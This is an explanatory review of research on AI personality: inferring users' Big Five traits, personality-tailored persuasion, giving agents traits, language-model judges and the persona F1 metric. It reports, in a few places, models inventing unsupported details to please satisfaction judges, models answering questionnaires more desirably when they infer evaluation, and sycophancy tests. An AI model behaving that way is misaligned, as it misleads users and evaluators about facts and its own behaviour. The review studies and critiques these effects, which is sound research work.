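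Averaging corrects a wrong score only if later messages update it. Suppose the first message wrongly moves the stored extraversion score from 3 to 4. If later messages correctly score 3 for extraversion, the error roughly halves with each update and almost disappears after five. But the system skips the update whenever all five traits score 3, since this usually means the message contains no evidence about personality. If the user really is average on every trait, the system discards the correct scores and keeps the error.

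A score of 3 can mean either that the user is average or that the message contains no evidence about the trait. If a user with a stored openness score of 4.5 writes only about being nervous, the model might give neuroticism a 5 and every other trait a 3. At λ = 0.9, the stored openness score then falls to 4.35, although the message had nothing to do with openness.

Averaging also doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes repeatedly. If it always takes polite messages as a sign of high agreeableness, the stored score settles at the wrong value whatever the λ schedule. The repeatability that Zhu and colleagues found doesn't protect against this, because a consistent misreading is also repeatable.

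The average can also reflect a mood rather than a trait. Once λ has reached 0.9, ten consecutive anxious messages with a neuroticism score of 5 raise a stored score of 2 to almost 4. A user could send that many during one bad afternoon, whereas traits persist over time.

### How well PersonaVLM matches its users

Nie and colleagues built their own test, Persona-MME, from long conversations with 200 invented users. On its personality alignment questions, a model has to judge whether a reply suits the user's personality, so guessing gives 50%. PersonaVLM scored 92.22%, compared with 55.00% for the model it was built on, 78.87% for GPT-4o and 92.25% for GPT-5.

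Training therefore brought a small model up to GPT-5's level on this test. This does not show that an assistant needs a running average of trait scores, because GPT-5 did just as well without PersonaVLM's mechanism. GPT-5 and the other commercial models compared, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also well behind today's best models.

To test whether the running average helps, the researchers removed it and ran P-SOUPS, an older benchmark in which the system chooses which of two replies fits a user profile. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 45.6%. This is some evidence that the running average helps, but it is hard to interpret because both scores are below the 50% normally expected from guessing.

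Nie and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare PersonaVLM's answers with GPT-4o's on 200 questions. It chose PersonaVLM's answer in 79% of cases and GPT-4o's in 16%, based on both factual accuracy and fit with the user's personality. No real users took part in any of these tests. A language model wrote the conversations around personalities that the researchers had assigned at random, so each simulated user had a known personality for the system to infer. The tests don't show how accurately PersonaVLM would score a real person's personality, or whether that person would prefer its replies.

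Running PersonaVLM locally, without a commercial company's model, keeps conversations away from that company, but it leaves some privacy concerns, although the paper states that it eliminates them. The system still stores a psychological profile that the user never wrote and may not know about, and anyone with access to the device might be able to read it. A neuroticism score indicates emotional vulnerability, which many people would not choose to disclose. The system also never deletes the original conversations. As the birthday reply shows, the assistant may state its estimate of the user's traits in a reply, where someone else looking at the screen could see it.

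### Traits as a guide to unstated preferences

Traits might help an assistant with subjects the user has never mentioned, though if trait scores are uncertain and sensitive, it could store what users say they like instead. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend who likes new experiences, finds parties draining and avoids small talk with strangers. When the friend asks what to do on Saturday, a system that searches past conversations by topic might find an old remark about a rooftop mixer and recommend that. Someone who knew the friend would suggest trying something new, alone or with a few people.

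Zhao and colleagues wrote 1,200 pairs of preferences and questions, 120 for each end of each Big Five trait. Each question has four possible answers, one of which suits a user with the paired preference. For neuroticism, they assumed that anxious people look for safety. In one illustration, a user high in neuroticism picks a three-hour layover between flights, while a user low in neuroticism picks 45 minutes to save time.

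They then asked Gemma 3, a small Google model, 200 of these questions, replacing the preference that would settle the answer with preferences from other areas of life. Without any preferences, it got 25.75% right, about what guessing would give. Five preferences reflecting a mixture of traits raised this only to 29.25%, but five that reflected the same trait as the question raised it to 63.00%. With same-trait preferences, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99.25% right.

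These results show that models can use a link between traits and preferences when one exists. They provide little evidence of how strong the link is in real people, because Zhao and colleagues wrote each preference to express a particular trait. The researchers checked the material with 15 people, who said they would choose the intended answer 91% of the time. But each person saw only questions matched to their own strongest trait, and most users have middling scores on all five traits rather than one extreme score.

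The older benchmark PrefEval is a fairer test because its preferences were not written around personality. Zhao and colleagues labelled them with traits afterwards. Accuracy was 46.25% without preferences, 67.50% with mixed preferences and 82.50% with preferences that shared the question's trait. Matching traits gave a smaller but still substantial advantage here, of 15 percentage points.

In real use, an assistant has to find which old preferences share a trait with a new question, so the researchers trained a search component to place questions and preferences with the same trait close together. On their own dataset, this raised Gemma's accuracy from 30.25% with ordinary search to 43.00%, still far below the 63.00% Gemma reached when the researchers chose the preferences.

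Trait labels were a poor substitute for the preferences themselves. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemma only the labels, without the preferences, it answered 37.75% of the questions correctly. It did well on users high in openness, extraversion or conscientiousness, but got almost none right for users low in those traits. When asked to name the trait behind a preference, Gemma again did worse on low traits, identifying every high trait but at most 40% of the examples for any low one. The researchers suspect that training on human approval makes models less likely to attribute unflattering traits to a user. If so, an assistant may treat a user who likes routine as if they were adventurous.

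### Adapting during a task

PACIFIC tests whether a model can choose the right option. In a real conversation, an assistant can also adapt its tone, its pace and how much reassurance it gives. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) simulated 9,000 conversations in which one language model, playing a customer, booked a hotel or restaurant through another. Each customer had one strong trait, such as extraversion or disagreeableness, and instructions to show it without naming it. GPT-4o, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.0 Flash each played both roles.

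The researchers compared three versions of the booking assistant. The first was neutral and had no personality information, the second had instructions to adapt to whatever personality the customer showed, and the third received the customer's actual trait. Two other language models then read pairs of conversations and chose the assistant that would probably have satisfied the customer more. They also rated truthfulness from 1 to 5, deducting points for claims that neither the booking database nor the conversation supported.

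In each pair in the table, the first number is the percentage of comparisons the adapting assistant won, and the second is the percentage the neutral assistant won. The rest were ties.

| Customer's trait | Told to adapt | Given the trait | Truthfulness: neutral → given the trait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High openness | 59–39 | 82–17 | 4.56 → 3.95 |
| High extraversion | 60–36 | 73–26 | 4.52 → 3.93 |
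| Low agreeableness | 55–44 | 32–68 | 4.55 → 4.51 |
| Low extraversion | 62–30 | 38–55 | 4.88 → 4.79 |
| Low openness | 55–34 | 42–49 | 4.83 → 4.87 |
| Average of all ten | 60–35 | 57–39 | 4.71 → 4.54 |

Telling the assistant the customer's true trait worked no better on average than instructing it to adapt, and for some customers it worked worse than telling it nothing. When told that a customer was disagreeable, Qwen3 and Gemini wrote hostile replies, which GPT-4o mostly avoided. Yet the judges' separate rating of how well the assistant adapted to the customer's trait rose from 1.29 to 3.17 out of 5 for disagreeable customers, so a reply can fit a user's profile better while being worse for the user.

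Introverted and conventional customers wrote only about seven words per message, and the judges seldom recognised their traits. An assistant given the trait label had little in the conversation to connect it to. Traits like these would also be hard to infer from a real user's short requests.

The assistant told to adapt still did better than the neutral one with such customers, but probably not by adapting to their traits. Its adaptation rating barely rose for introverted customers, from 2.18 to 2.27, and fell slightly for conventional ones. The instruction may just have made the assistant more attentive. The assistant also met the customers' requirements slightly better with the instruction, scoring 4.53 against 4.41 for the neutral version.

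The label increased satisfaction most, and reduced truthfulness most, for customers high in openness and extraversion. An assistant trying to excite an adventurous customer may describe a restaurant's atmosphere in ways the database does not support. Because the judges were comparing satisfaction, appealing but invented details could help the assistant win, even though they might disappoint a customer who visited the restaurant.

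To check the judges, the researchers asked people to compare 175 of the pairs. When there was a clear preference, they agreed with the judges 76.3% of the time and with one another 65.1% of the time. So the judges are reasonable substitutes for human observers, but those observers were guessing what an imaginary customer would have liked.

### What real users prefer

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. They measured extraversion with a questionnaire, so the study did not rely on a system to infer it correctly. Each person then spent a few minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with GPT-5, which played either an extravert or an introvert.

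Introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extraverts did, the opposite of what we would expect if people liked assistants that resemble them. The correlation between a user's extraversion and their rating of the introverted assistant was 0.18 for competence, 0.19 for trust and 0.24 for satisfaction. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted assistant about equally. Whether the assistant shared the user's opinion affected the ratings more than either personality did.

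Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. Perhaps users have also become used to outgoing chatbots. If either explanation is right, copying the user's trait is the wrong way to adapt, even when the trait score is perfectly accurate. The experiment covers only one trait and one short debate, and a quieter assistant might do better after months of everyday use.

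Aral and Ju report that pairing people with an assistant whose personality suits them improves performance. In an experiment described in WBOC's press release *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?*, they paired more than 1,200 Americans with agents that had different Big Five traits. They also co-founded a company that is developing this kind of personalisation, so independent replication would be especially useful.

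### Persuasion

A trait profile might also help a company or political campaign influence the user. Zhu and colleagues point to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over Facebook data, as the best-known warning about inferring personality from people's online behaviour. Language models make it easier to use such inferences to influence people, because they can write a different message for every recipient.

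Early experiments suggested that adapting messages to people's traits would make them more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than untailored ones. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 440 people and then another 804 rated real political adverts. They found an advert more persuasive when its appeal to openness was closer to their own level of openness, even after the analysis accounted for differences between people and between adverts.

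For *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone adverts aimed at people high in openness or neuroticism, and 400 people each rated one advert written by the model or by a human. People high in openness rated the model's openness advert 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else. Their intention to buy was 0.45 points higher and their interest in learning more 0.60 points higher. The neuroticism advert had no such effect. If anything, people high in neuroticism liked it less than others did.

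The openness result may overstate the effect of matching. It comes from comparing two groups who read the same advert, and people high in openness might be keener on any new phone. Comparing matched and unmatched adverts among similar people would be a better test.

Ratings are also a poor guide to actual persuasion. Eder and colleagues measured users' opinions before and after the conversation. Users found assistants that already agreed with them more persuasive, but these assistants changed their opinions less. The extraverted assistant moved opinions by 0.198 points on average and the introverted one by 0.200, and matching the user's extraversion made no significant difference. This experiment is the strongest evidence here on personality matching because it used live conversation, a large sample and a recent model. The researchers chose the sample size to detect small effects, so they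 could have missed very small ones, which could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people.

Results also vary with the subject of the message. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao describe the effects of personality tailoring as inconsistent across contexts. They ran three experiments with 618 people to test how the product or action being recommended changes those effects. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that some large studies found targeting individuals little better than a strong generic message.

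*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports a larger, frequently cited effect. In its experiment, 900 people took part in short debates, and GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human debater. But that information was demographic and included no inferred trait scores.

In two studies of charity appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of the two studies. A campaign that relied on traits inferred from ordinary conversation would often send people mismatched messages, since the highest correlation for any trait in the interview study was only 0.25.

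## Can an agent be given a Big Five personality that shows in conversation?

Inferring a real user's traits is hard, but the developer of an agent chooses its trait scores and only has to make them show in conversation. In 2019 Zheng and colleagues considered even this impractical for large neural systems, because the traits show too subtly in language and labelled dialogues are too expensive. Their dataset contained 56 million messages from 8.5 million Weibo users. They could collect age, gender and location along with the messages, but getting Big Five scores would have required collecting millions of questionnaires or having annotators read the messages.

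Neural systems learn from examples, and few dialogues came with trait scores. Older systems with hand-built rules didn't need such data. PERSONAGE, from 2007, generated sentences using adjustable settings that its designers had linked to the Big Five through word choice. For example, extraverts use more social and positive words, and people high in neuroticism use more negative ones.

### Synthetic conversations

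Large language models made example conversations cheap to produce. *PersonalityChat* (Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to write 10,907 conversations, as many as Persona-Chat contains, for about $15.

ChatGPT first read the Persona-Chat profiles and guessed how each person might score on the Big Five, choosing "probably high", "probably low" or "no clues" for each trait. One profile describes someone who uses tanning beds, loves spending money, is high maintenance, diets a lot and listens to Britney Spears. ChatGPT guessed low conscientiousness, high extraversion and high neuroticism, the last because dieting might reflect insecurity about appearance.

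ChatGPT's guesses about Big Five traits lean on stereotypes, but on 100 profiles they differed from human annotators' labels on an average of only 1.88 of the five traits, compared with 3.42 for random labels. ChatGPT rarely answered "high" where a person answered "low", or the reverse.

The researchers then picked one to three traits for each profile, sometimes adding one at random. ChatGPT wrote a whole conversation in which one speaker had both the profile and the traits. The researchers filtered out the worst cases of speakers simply announcing a trait, as in "I am a very conscientious person."

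To find out whether a model could learn from these conversations, they trained BART, a small language model, and generated 500 pairs of dialogues. The agent had a high level of one trait in one dialogue and a low level in the other. Two annotators chose the dialogue in which the agent showed more of the trait:

| Trait | Chose the "high" agent | Tie | Chose the "low" agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Openness | 66% | 18% | 16% |
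| Conscientiousness | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| Extraversion | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Agreeableness | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| Neuroticism | 42% | 46% | 14% |

Openness, extraversion and agreeableness came through clearly. For conscientiousness and neuroticism, ties were the most common answer and the annotators often disagreed with each other, so Zheng and colleagues' worry about subtlety still applied to those two traits.

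### Steering replies with BIG5-CHAT

PersonalityChat contains ChatGPT's version of an extravert, which may not resemble a real one. For *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the team that developed PAL) started from people's own writing. They objected to prompts such as "You are the life of the party" because these describe experiences that language models don't have. Such phrases also often come from the questionnaires that researchers then use to test the model.

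They used 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores. For each trait, they trained a copy of Llama 3 8B to write like someone high or low on it. These trait models had learned to write posts rather than replies, so the researchers combined each with an ordinary language model:

1. The system takes a line of dialogue from SODA, a collection of everyday conversations written by GPT-3.5.
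2. The ordinary model writes the first five words of the reply.
3. For the next word, both models give every word in the vocabulary a score, called a logit.
4. The system adds the two sets of scores: z_combined = z_base + γ × z_trait.
5. Softmax turns the sums into probabilities, and the system draws a word and returns to step 3.

γ controls how strongly the trait model affects the reply. Suppose the ordinary model gives "party" and "book" a score of 2 each, so they are equally likely, and a high-extraversion model gives them 3 and 1. With γ = 0.5, half of each trait score is added to the ordinary score. The totals are 3.5 and 2.5, which makes "party" about 2.7 times as likely as "book". With γ = 1, it becomes about 7.4 times as likely.

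The researchers generated a high and a low reply for each trait in 10,000 scenarios, 100,000 replies in all. To check the trait models, they trained a classifier to recognise trait levels in text. It identified the intended level in 80.4% of the trait models' posts and 59.2% of posts by a prompted GPT-4o mini. But the classifier had learned from the same collection of Facebook posts as the trait models, which gave those models an advantage.

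Li and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on the replies and compared the trained models with prompted versions. The table gives average scores, from 1 to 5, on the 44-item Big Five Inventory for models assigned a high or low level of a trait. Fine-tuning here means next-token training on the replies. DPO also shows the model a reply with the opposite trait level as a bad example.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: high / low | Llama 3 70B: high / low |
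|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction in the prompt | 4.7 / 2.0 | 5.0 / 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 4.8 / 2.0 | 5.0 / 1.3 |
| DPO | 4.6 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.4 |

The researchers concluded that training works better than prompting, but the advantage is small and mostly limited to low trait levels. With the larger model, prompting alone achieved the maximum score for high trait levels.

Training did matter for side effects. Without a personality, the 70B model averaged 59.8% on two maths tests. Instructing it to be highly neurotic cut the average to 29.1%. Training it for the same trait with DPO cut the average to 22.1%, while fine-tuning left it at 59.4%. A developer who wants a neurotic character that is still good at maths should therefore choose the method carefully.

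### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

The high scores in BIG5-CHAT measure how the models answered a questionnaire. A model told that it is extraverted can agree that it is "talkative" just by connecting the two words, and may still write the same replies as before. It may also have seen the questionnaire during training. The test situation can affect its answers too. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes earlier work in which models gave more socially desirable answers once they could infer that they were being evaluated.

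In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one experiment, they gave the models an agreeable persona and tested them for sycophancy. They asked each model to answer a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and checked whether the model switched sides.

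The persona strongly raised the models' agreeableness scores but had a weak and inconsistent effect on how often they gave in. A persona with strong self-control also changed the models' questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on their risk-taking in a card game.

Among the study's models without assigned traits, only about 24% of the links between questionnaire scores and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, which is about what chance would give. The largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, so the gap between questionnaire scores and behaviour may narrow in more capable models.

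These tasks are a poor test of conversational personality. An agreeable agent could be warm and considerate without changing its opinion on a moral dilemma, which is probably what most developers would want. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) covers written responses more directly. It collected 2,500 of them and also found a gap between self-report and behaviour, but it measured five traits designed for language models, not the Big Five.

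### What shows in a conversation

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) notes that most evaluations cover a single turn. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) used ten-turn dialogues between two copies of GPT-5.2. They gave one copy a high level of one trait or no trait. They also made it a chat partner, a shop assistant or a customer, and told it to express itself emotionally, rationally or in no particular way. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated that copy's traits from the dialogue.

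The next table shows roughly how much of the variation in each rating came from each instruction. The rest came from combinations of instructions and from chance differences between dialogues. Each row covers 360 English dialogues, half with an instruction to show that trait and half with no trait instruction.

| Rated trait | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
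| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

The style instruction affected how conscientious the agent seemed far more than an instruction to be conscientious did. This may partly be because models already seem conscientious and agreeable by default, so telling them to be high in these traits changes little. Low levels of a trait can also be hard to detect. In a study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, judges mistook the terse style of simulated introverts for the model's default manner.

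Every chat partner instructed to be neurotic got the maximum neuroticism rating, even when also told to be rational. So a prompt can make at least some traits obvious in a current model, but perhaps too obvious, because a believable character may need to be only slightly anxious.

### Setting traits by degree

In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) tried to give an agent any combination of the five traits, each at a level from 0 to 100. A small network, the encoder, turns the five numbers into a "soft prompt" of 64 vectors, which the system puts before the conversation. The language model processes these vectors like words, although they don't correspond to any.

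The first stage of training updates only the encoder and leaves the language model fixed. The encoder learns from about 46,000 replies whose writers have known or assigned traits. About 30,000 of these come from BIG5-CHAT, which includes only high and low trait levels. The other 16,000 are Reddit comments by people with Big Five scores, and they cover the levels in between.

The encoder also learns from questionnaires. For a target level b and a five-point item, the system calculates the answer that a person at that level should give:

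ordinary item: answer = 1 + 4 × b/100

reversed item: answer = 5 − 4 × b/100

It rounds the result to a whole number. An agent with an extraversion target of 75 should give 4 to an item about being talkative and 2 to an item about being quiet.

The soft prompt made replies less natural, so the second stage trains a small add-on to the language model. For each of 200 random profiles, the model writes five candidate replies. Llama 3.1 70B scores their naturalness from 0 to 100 and estimates the traits they express. Each reply then gets a reward:

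reward = naturalness − λ × trait error

The trait error is the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and target levels, and λ is normally 1. A reply with a naturalness of 75 and an error of 10 scores 65, higher than a perfectly natural reply with an error of 50. The best and worst candidates form a pair for DPO, which PAL also uses.

### Two agents talk for ten turns

To test the result, Cho and colleagues gave two agents independent random profiles and had them talk for ten turns on topics chosen to bring out a particular trait, such as daily habits for conscientiousness and a stressful deadline for neuroticism. A judge decided which agent showed more of that trait. Trait accuracy is the percentage of judgments that match the order of the two targets, so guessing gives 50%. Even a perfect system would probably fall short of 100%, because some targets are almost equal. With uniformly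 random targets, about 19% of pairs differ by less than 10 points.

They compared FATE-5 with four other methods. Prompting used the numerical format from *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025). Steering vectors push the model's internal activity in a direction associated with a trait. PsychAdapter and DPG use trained networks to convert the scores into changes inside the model. Three language models judged 100 dialogues for each method and model. The first table gives trait accuracy in per cent:

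| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 13B | Llama 3 8B, human raters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 63.7 | 65.3 | 51.3 | 73.3 |
| Steering vectors | 77.3 | 74.3 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| PsychAdapter | 77.0 | 78.7 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| DPG | 66.7 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

The second gives naturalness from 0 to 100:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 13B | Llama 3 8B, human raters |
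|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 39.4 | 54.1 | 39.8 | 74.4 |
| Steering vectors | 2.6 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter | 14.7 | 28.2 | 21.0 | 53.6 |
| DPG | 33.8 | 34.8 | 26.9 | 66.2 |
| FATE-5 | 43.0 | 39.1 | 45.4 | 67.8 |

Steering vectors made the traits easy to recognise but made the dialogues unnatural. FATE-5's trait accuracy was two points lower than that of steering vectors on Llama, two points higher on Gemma and almost eight points lower on OLMo, but its dialogues were much more natural on all three models. FATE-5 also had higher trait accuracy than prompting on all three, though on Gemma the prompted dialogues were considerably more natural.

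Fifty-nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 50 of the Llama dialogues. They saw a description of the trait, such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic", but not its name. FATE-5 scored 5.4 points higher than prompting on trait accuracy and 6.6 points lower on naturalness. About 20 people rated each dialogue, so each dialogue's average rating is fairly stable. But there were only ten dialogues per method, two for each trait, which is too few to show that FATE-5 expresses traits better than a prompt.

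The wording of the prompt mattered too. In a test on Llama, the researchers added short descriptions to the numbers, such as "imaginative, curious, and open to new experiences" for an openness of 75. With this prompt, trait accuracy was 69.0%, which closed almost half the gap, and naturalness was 46.2, higher than with FATE-5. All three models are small and date from 2024, so a current model might follow such a prompt better.

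Trait accuracy also does not measure whether an agent shows the right amount of a trait. If two agents with extraversion targets of 90 and 80 behave like people at 40 and 30, the judge can still rank them correctly. Cho and colleagues relied on questionnaires to measure exact levels.

### When the two tests disagree

The agents answered two questionnaires that had not been used in training. With FATE-5, target and questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. Its typical error was 8.9 to 12.4 points out of 100, compared with 18.0 to 25.4 for prompting and about 29 for a program that always answers 50. FATE-5 had an advantage on this test because it was the only method trained to answer questionnaires.

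With the other methods, the two tests can give very different results. When OLMo was prompted with a personality and had to answer the questionnaire with a single digit, its scores followed the targets closely (a correlation of 0.94), but its trait accuracy in conversation was 51.3%, close to chance. On Llama, steering vectors had the highest trait accuracy according to the language-model judges, but their questionnaire error was 28.8, no better than always answering 50. A developer who chose a method by questionnaire could therefore pick one that gives the agent no noticeable personality in conversation, or reject one that does.

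Questionnaires still seem useful for training. Leaving them out of FATE-5's first stage reduced trait accuracy on Llama from 75.3% to 51.3%. Learning to answer them alongside real replies apparently helped the encoder represent the traits, although correct answers don't guarantee matching behaviour. Ten turns are too few to show whether a personality lasts, and keeping facts consistent over a long conversation is a separate problem.

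### Can a language model judge personality?

Most of these dialogue results depend on language models as judges, and an early comparison of such judges with people was encouraging. Pal, Das and Srihari (2024), in *Beyond Discrete Personas*, used Llama 3 70B to turn Reddit users' journal entries into about 418,000 dialogues, a dataset called Journal Intensive Conversations. GPT-4o and three doctoral students rated the traits in 1,000 of the dialogues on a scale of 1 to 5.

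| Trait | GPT-4o with each person | People with one another |
|---|---:|---:|
| Openness | 0.74–0.77 | 0.53–0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.79–0.83 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Extraversion | 0.79–0.80 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Agreeableness | 0.77–0.79 | 0.57–0.63 |
| Neuroticism | 0.92–0.93 | 0.85–0.87 |

GPT-4o's correlations are almost suspiciously high. If people's openness ratings correlate at about 0.56 with one another, even a perfect measure of what their ratings share would correlate at only about 0.75 (the square root of 0.56) with each person's ratings. GPT-4o reached this limit on all five traits. It may have judged the traits very well, but the same pattern would appear if the students had seen its ratings before giving their own.

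Later checks gave less impressive results. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a language model and one of the researchers gave the same Big Five rating in 62% of 50 cases and were within one point in 88%. Nagao and colleagues had a second model, o3-mini, re-rate their English dialogues. Its ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. The team did not compare either model's ratings with human ratings.

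In the FATE-5 study, people and language models agreed well on naturalness, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 50 dialogues. Cho and colleagues report no such correlation for traits, on which people and models ranked the methods differently. On Llama, the models ranked PsychAdapter second of five and people ranked it fourth, though people saw only ten of its dialogues.

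## What does persona F1 measure, and how is it calculated?

Persona F1 measures only how much of a profile's vocabulary appears in an agent's reply. A program calculates it by counting the profile words that the reply contains. This makes profile facts easier to check than whether an agent sounds extraverted, which takes a human or a language model to judge. Researchers introduced persona F1 in 2019, when the usual problem was that models ignored their profiles.

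### Two scores with the same name

Many papers on Persona-Chat report a score labelled just "F1", which normally compares the reply with the reference reply without using the profile. Dinan and colleagues used this version in the ConvAI2 competition and counted every word. *TransferTransfo* (2019), which describes the entry that won the competition's automatic round, defines the score over content words only, so even reference F1 has more than one definition.

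*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) gives two examples of how reference F1 can mislead. In the first, the human reply is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year," and the model produces the same sentence with "No" instead of "Yes". Eight of the nine words match, so F1 is 0.89. In the second, the human reply is "I enjoy visiting Disney World annually" and the model produces "Yeah, we go there every year — it's my favorite trip." No words match, so F1 is 0, although the two replies mean much the same thing.

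They also retested LAPDOG, a 2023 system that supplements the agent's persona with retrieved stories. LAPDOG had a slightly higher reference F1 than the same model without stories (18.06 against 17.23 out of 100), but two people and two language models gave its replies a slightly lower average rating (2.43 against 2.71 out of 5). The difference in ratings was not statistically significant. For individual replies, the two people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with each other, but only 0.09 and 0.19 with F1. These figures are rough because they come from 20 dialogues. ConvAI2 had a similar result on a larger scale. The Hugging Face team had the highest F1, 19.5, but Lost in Conversation, whose F1 was 17.77, won the human evaluation.

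Persona F1 compares the generated reply with the profile, so it avoids one weakness of reference F1, which treats a single human reply as the only right answer.

### The formula

Lian and colleagues, who developed the PostKS method for selecting profile sentences, introduced persona F1 under the name Knowledge F1. They adapted it from *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of conversations that draw on Wikipedia articles. In Persona-Chat, the "knowledge" is the speaker's profile.

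The calculation starts by removing stopwords, which are common words such as "I", "is" and "the". W_Y is the set of different words left in the reply, and W_K is the set left in the whole profile. The symbol ∩ means the words that both sets contain, and the vertical bars mean the number of words in a set:

recall = |W_Y ∩ W_K| / |W_K|

precision = |W_Y ∩ W_K| / |W_Y|

F1 combines the two in the same way as for a reference reply, which here simplifies to:

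F1 = 2 × |W_Y ∩ W_K| / (|W_Y| + |W_K|)

In one of the paper's examples, the partner says, "I like all music. How about you?" The agent's profile includes "I hate broccoli. Rock music is my favorite. I am afraid of the dark." These sentences contain seven content words: hate, broccoli, rock, music, favorite, afraid and dark.

PostKS generated the reply "I love rock music. What is your favorite band?" It has five content words (love, rock, music, favorite and band), three of which are in the profile. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/7, and F1 is 6/12, or 0.50.

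If the agent had instead replied, "I hate rock music. Broccoli is my favorite," it would have reversed two facts about itself. But all five content words in the reply appear in the profile, so precision is 1, recall is 5/7, and F1 rises to 0.83. The reply "Guitar bands are what I like best" would have been faithful to the profile and answered the question, but it shares no content words with the profile, so it scores 0.

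Negation causes a similar problem, because common stopword lists include "not". Once stopwords are removed, "Rock music is not my favorite" is identical to the profile sentence it denies. It scores 0.60, more than the PostKS reply.

The formula also leaves out the partner's message. One of the older models in the paper answered the question about music with "I don't like broccoli. What about you?", which scores 0.22. Another gave a sensible answer, "I like all kinds of music. What do you do?", which scores only 0.20.

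### Why good scores are so low

The scores that Lian and colleagues reported on Persona-Chat look tiny by the standards of most tests:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Persona F1 | Human rating (0–2) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequence-to-sequence, no profile | 0.0042 | 0.0172 | 0.0066 | 0.70 |
| Best earlier model with the profile | 0.0146 | 0.0567 | 0.0223 | 0.81 |
| PostKS (fusion version) | 0.0574 | 0.2137 | 0.0870 | 0.97 |
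| Lost in Conversation | 0.0308 | 0.0956 | 0.0446 | 1.26 |
| Lost in Conversation with PostKS | 0.1043 | 0.3423 | 0.1529 | 1.33 |

Persona F1 scores are low because recall counts the whole profile, while a normal reply uses one fact at most. Suppose a profile has five facts with three content words each. A reply with five content words, including all three from one fact, has an F1 of 6/20, or 0.30. If one in three of the agent's replies is like this and the others contain no profile words, its average F1 is 0.10. To score 1, a reply would have to contain all 15 content words of the profile and no others, which would be undesirable in a conversation.

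Persona F1 also depends on the size of the profile. Lian and colleagues also tested their models on Wizard of Wikipedia, where the average collection of knowledge has about 68 sentences, compared with 4.5 in a Persona-Chat profile. The model with no access to the knowledge had a precision of 0.58 on familiar topics, because such a large collection contains many of the words any reply on the topic would use. Its recall was below 0.01. A user profile built up over months of conversation would probably also produce high precision and very low recall, whether or not the assistant used it.

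Reply length also affects persona F1. If PostKS had followed its remark about rock music with advice containing ten more content words, none of them in the profile, its F1 would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.27, although it would have revealed just as much about itself. But extra words can also match the profile by chance. Shin and colleagues tested four recent language models, including GPT-4.1, which averaged about 0.05 on Persona-Chat even without a persona in the prompt. That is nearly eight times the score of Lian and colleagues' model without a profile. Length is a likely reason, since the recent models' replies to messages that touched on a persona topic averaged 57 tokens without a persona.

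With the full persona in the prompt, the recent models averaged about 0.075, slightly below the 0.0870 of PostKS. It is hard to believe that GPT-4.1 and its peers use a persona less than a small network from 2019, as comparing scores across the two papers would suggest.

On MBTI-S2Conv, a dataset with longer and more descriptive personas, the recent models scored 0.115 for messages on a persona topic, both with the full persona and with none. Shin and colleagues attribute this to longer replies, which diluted the overlap with the persona. Replies to these messages averaged 134 tokens with the full persona, compared with 70 on Persona-Chat.

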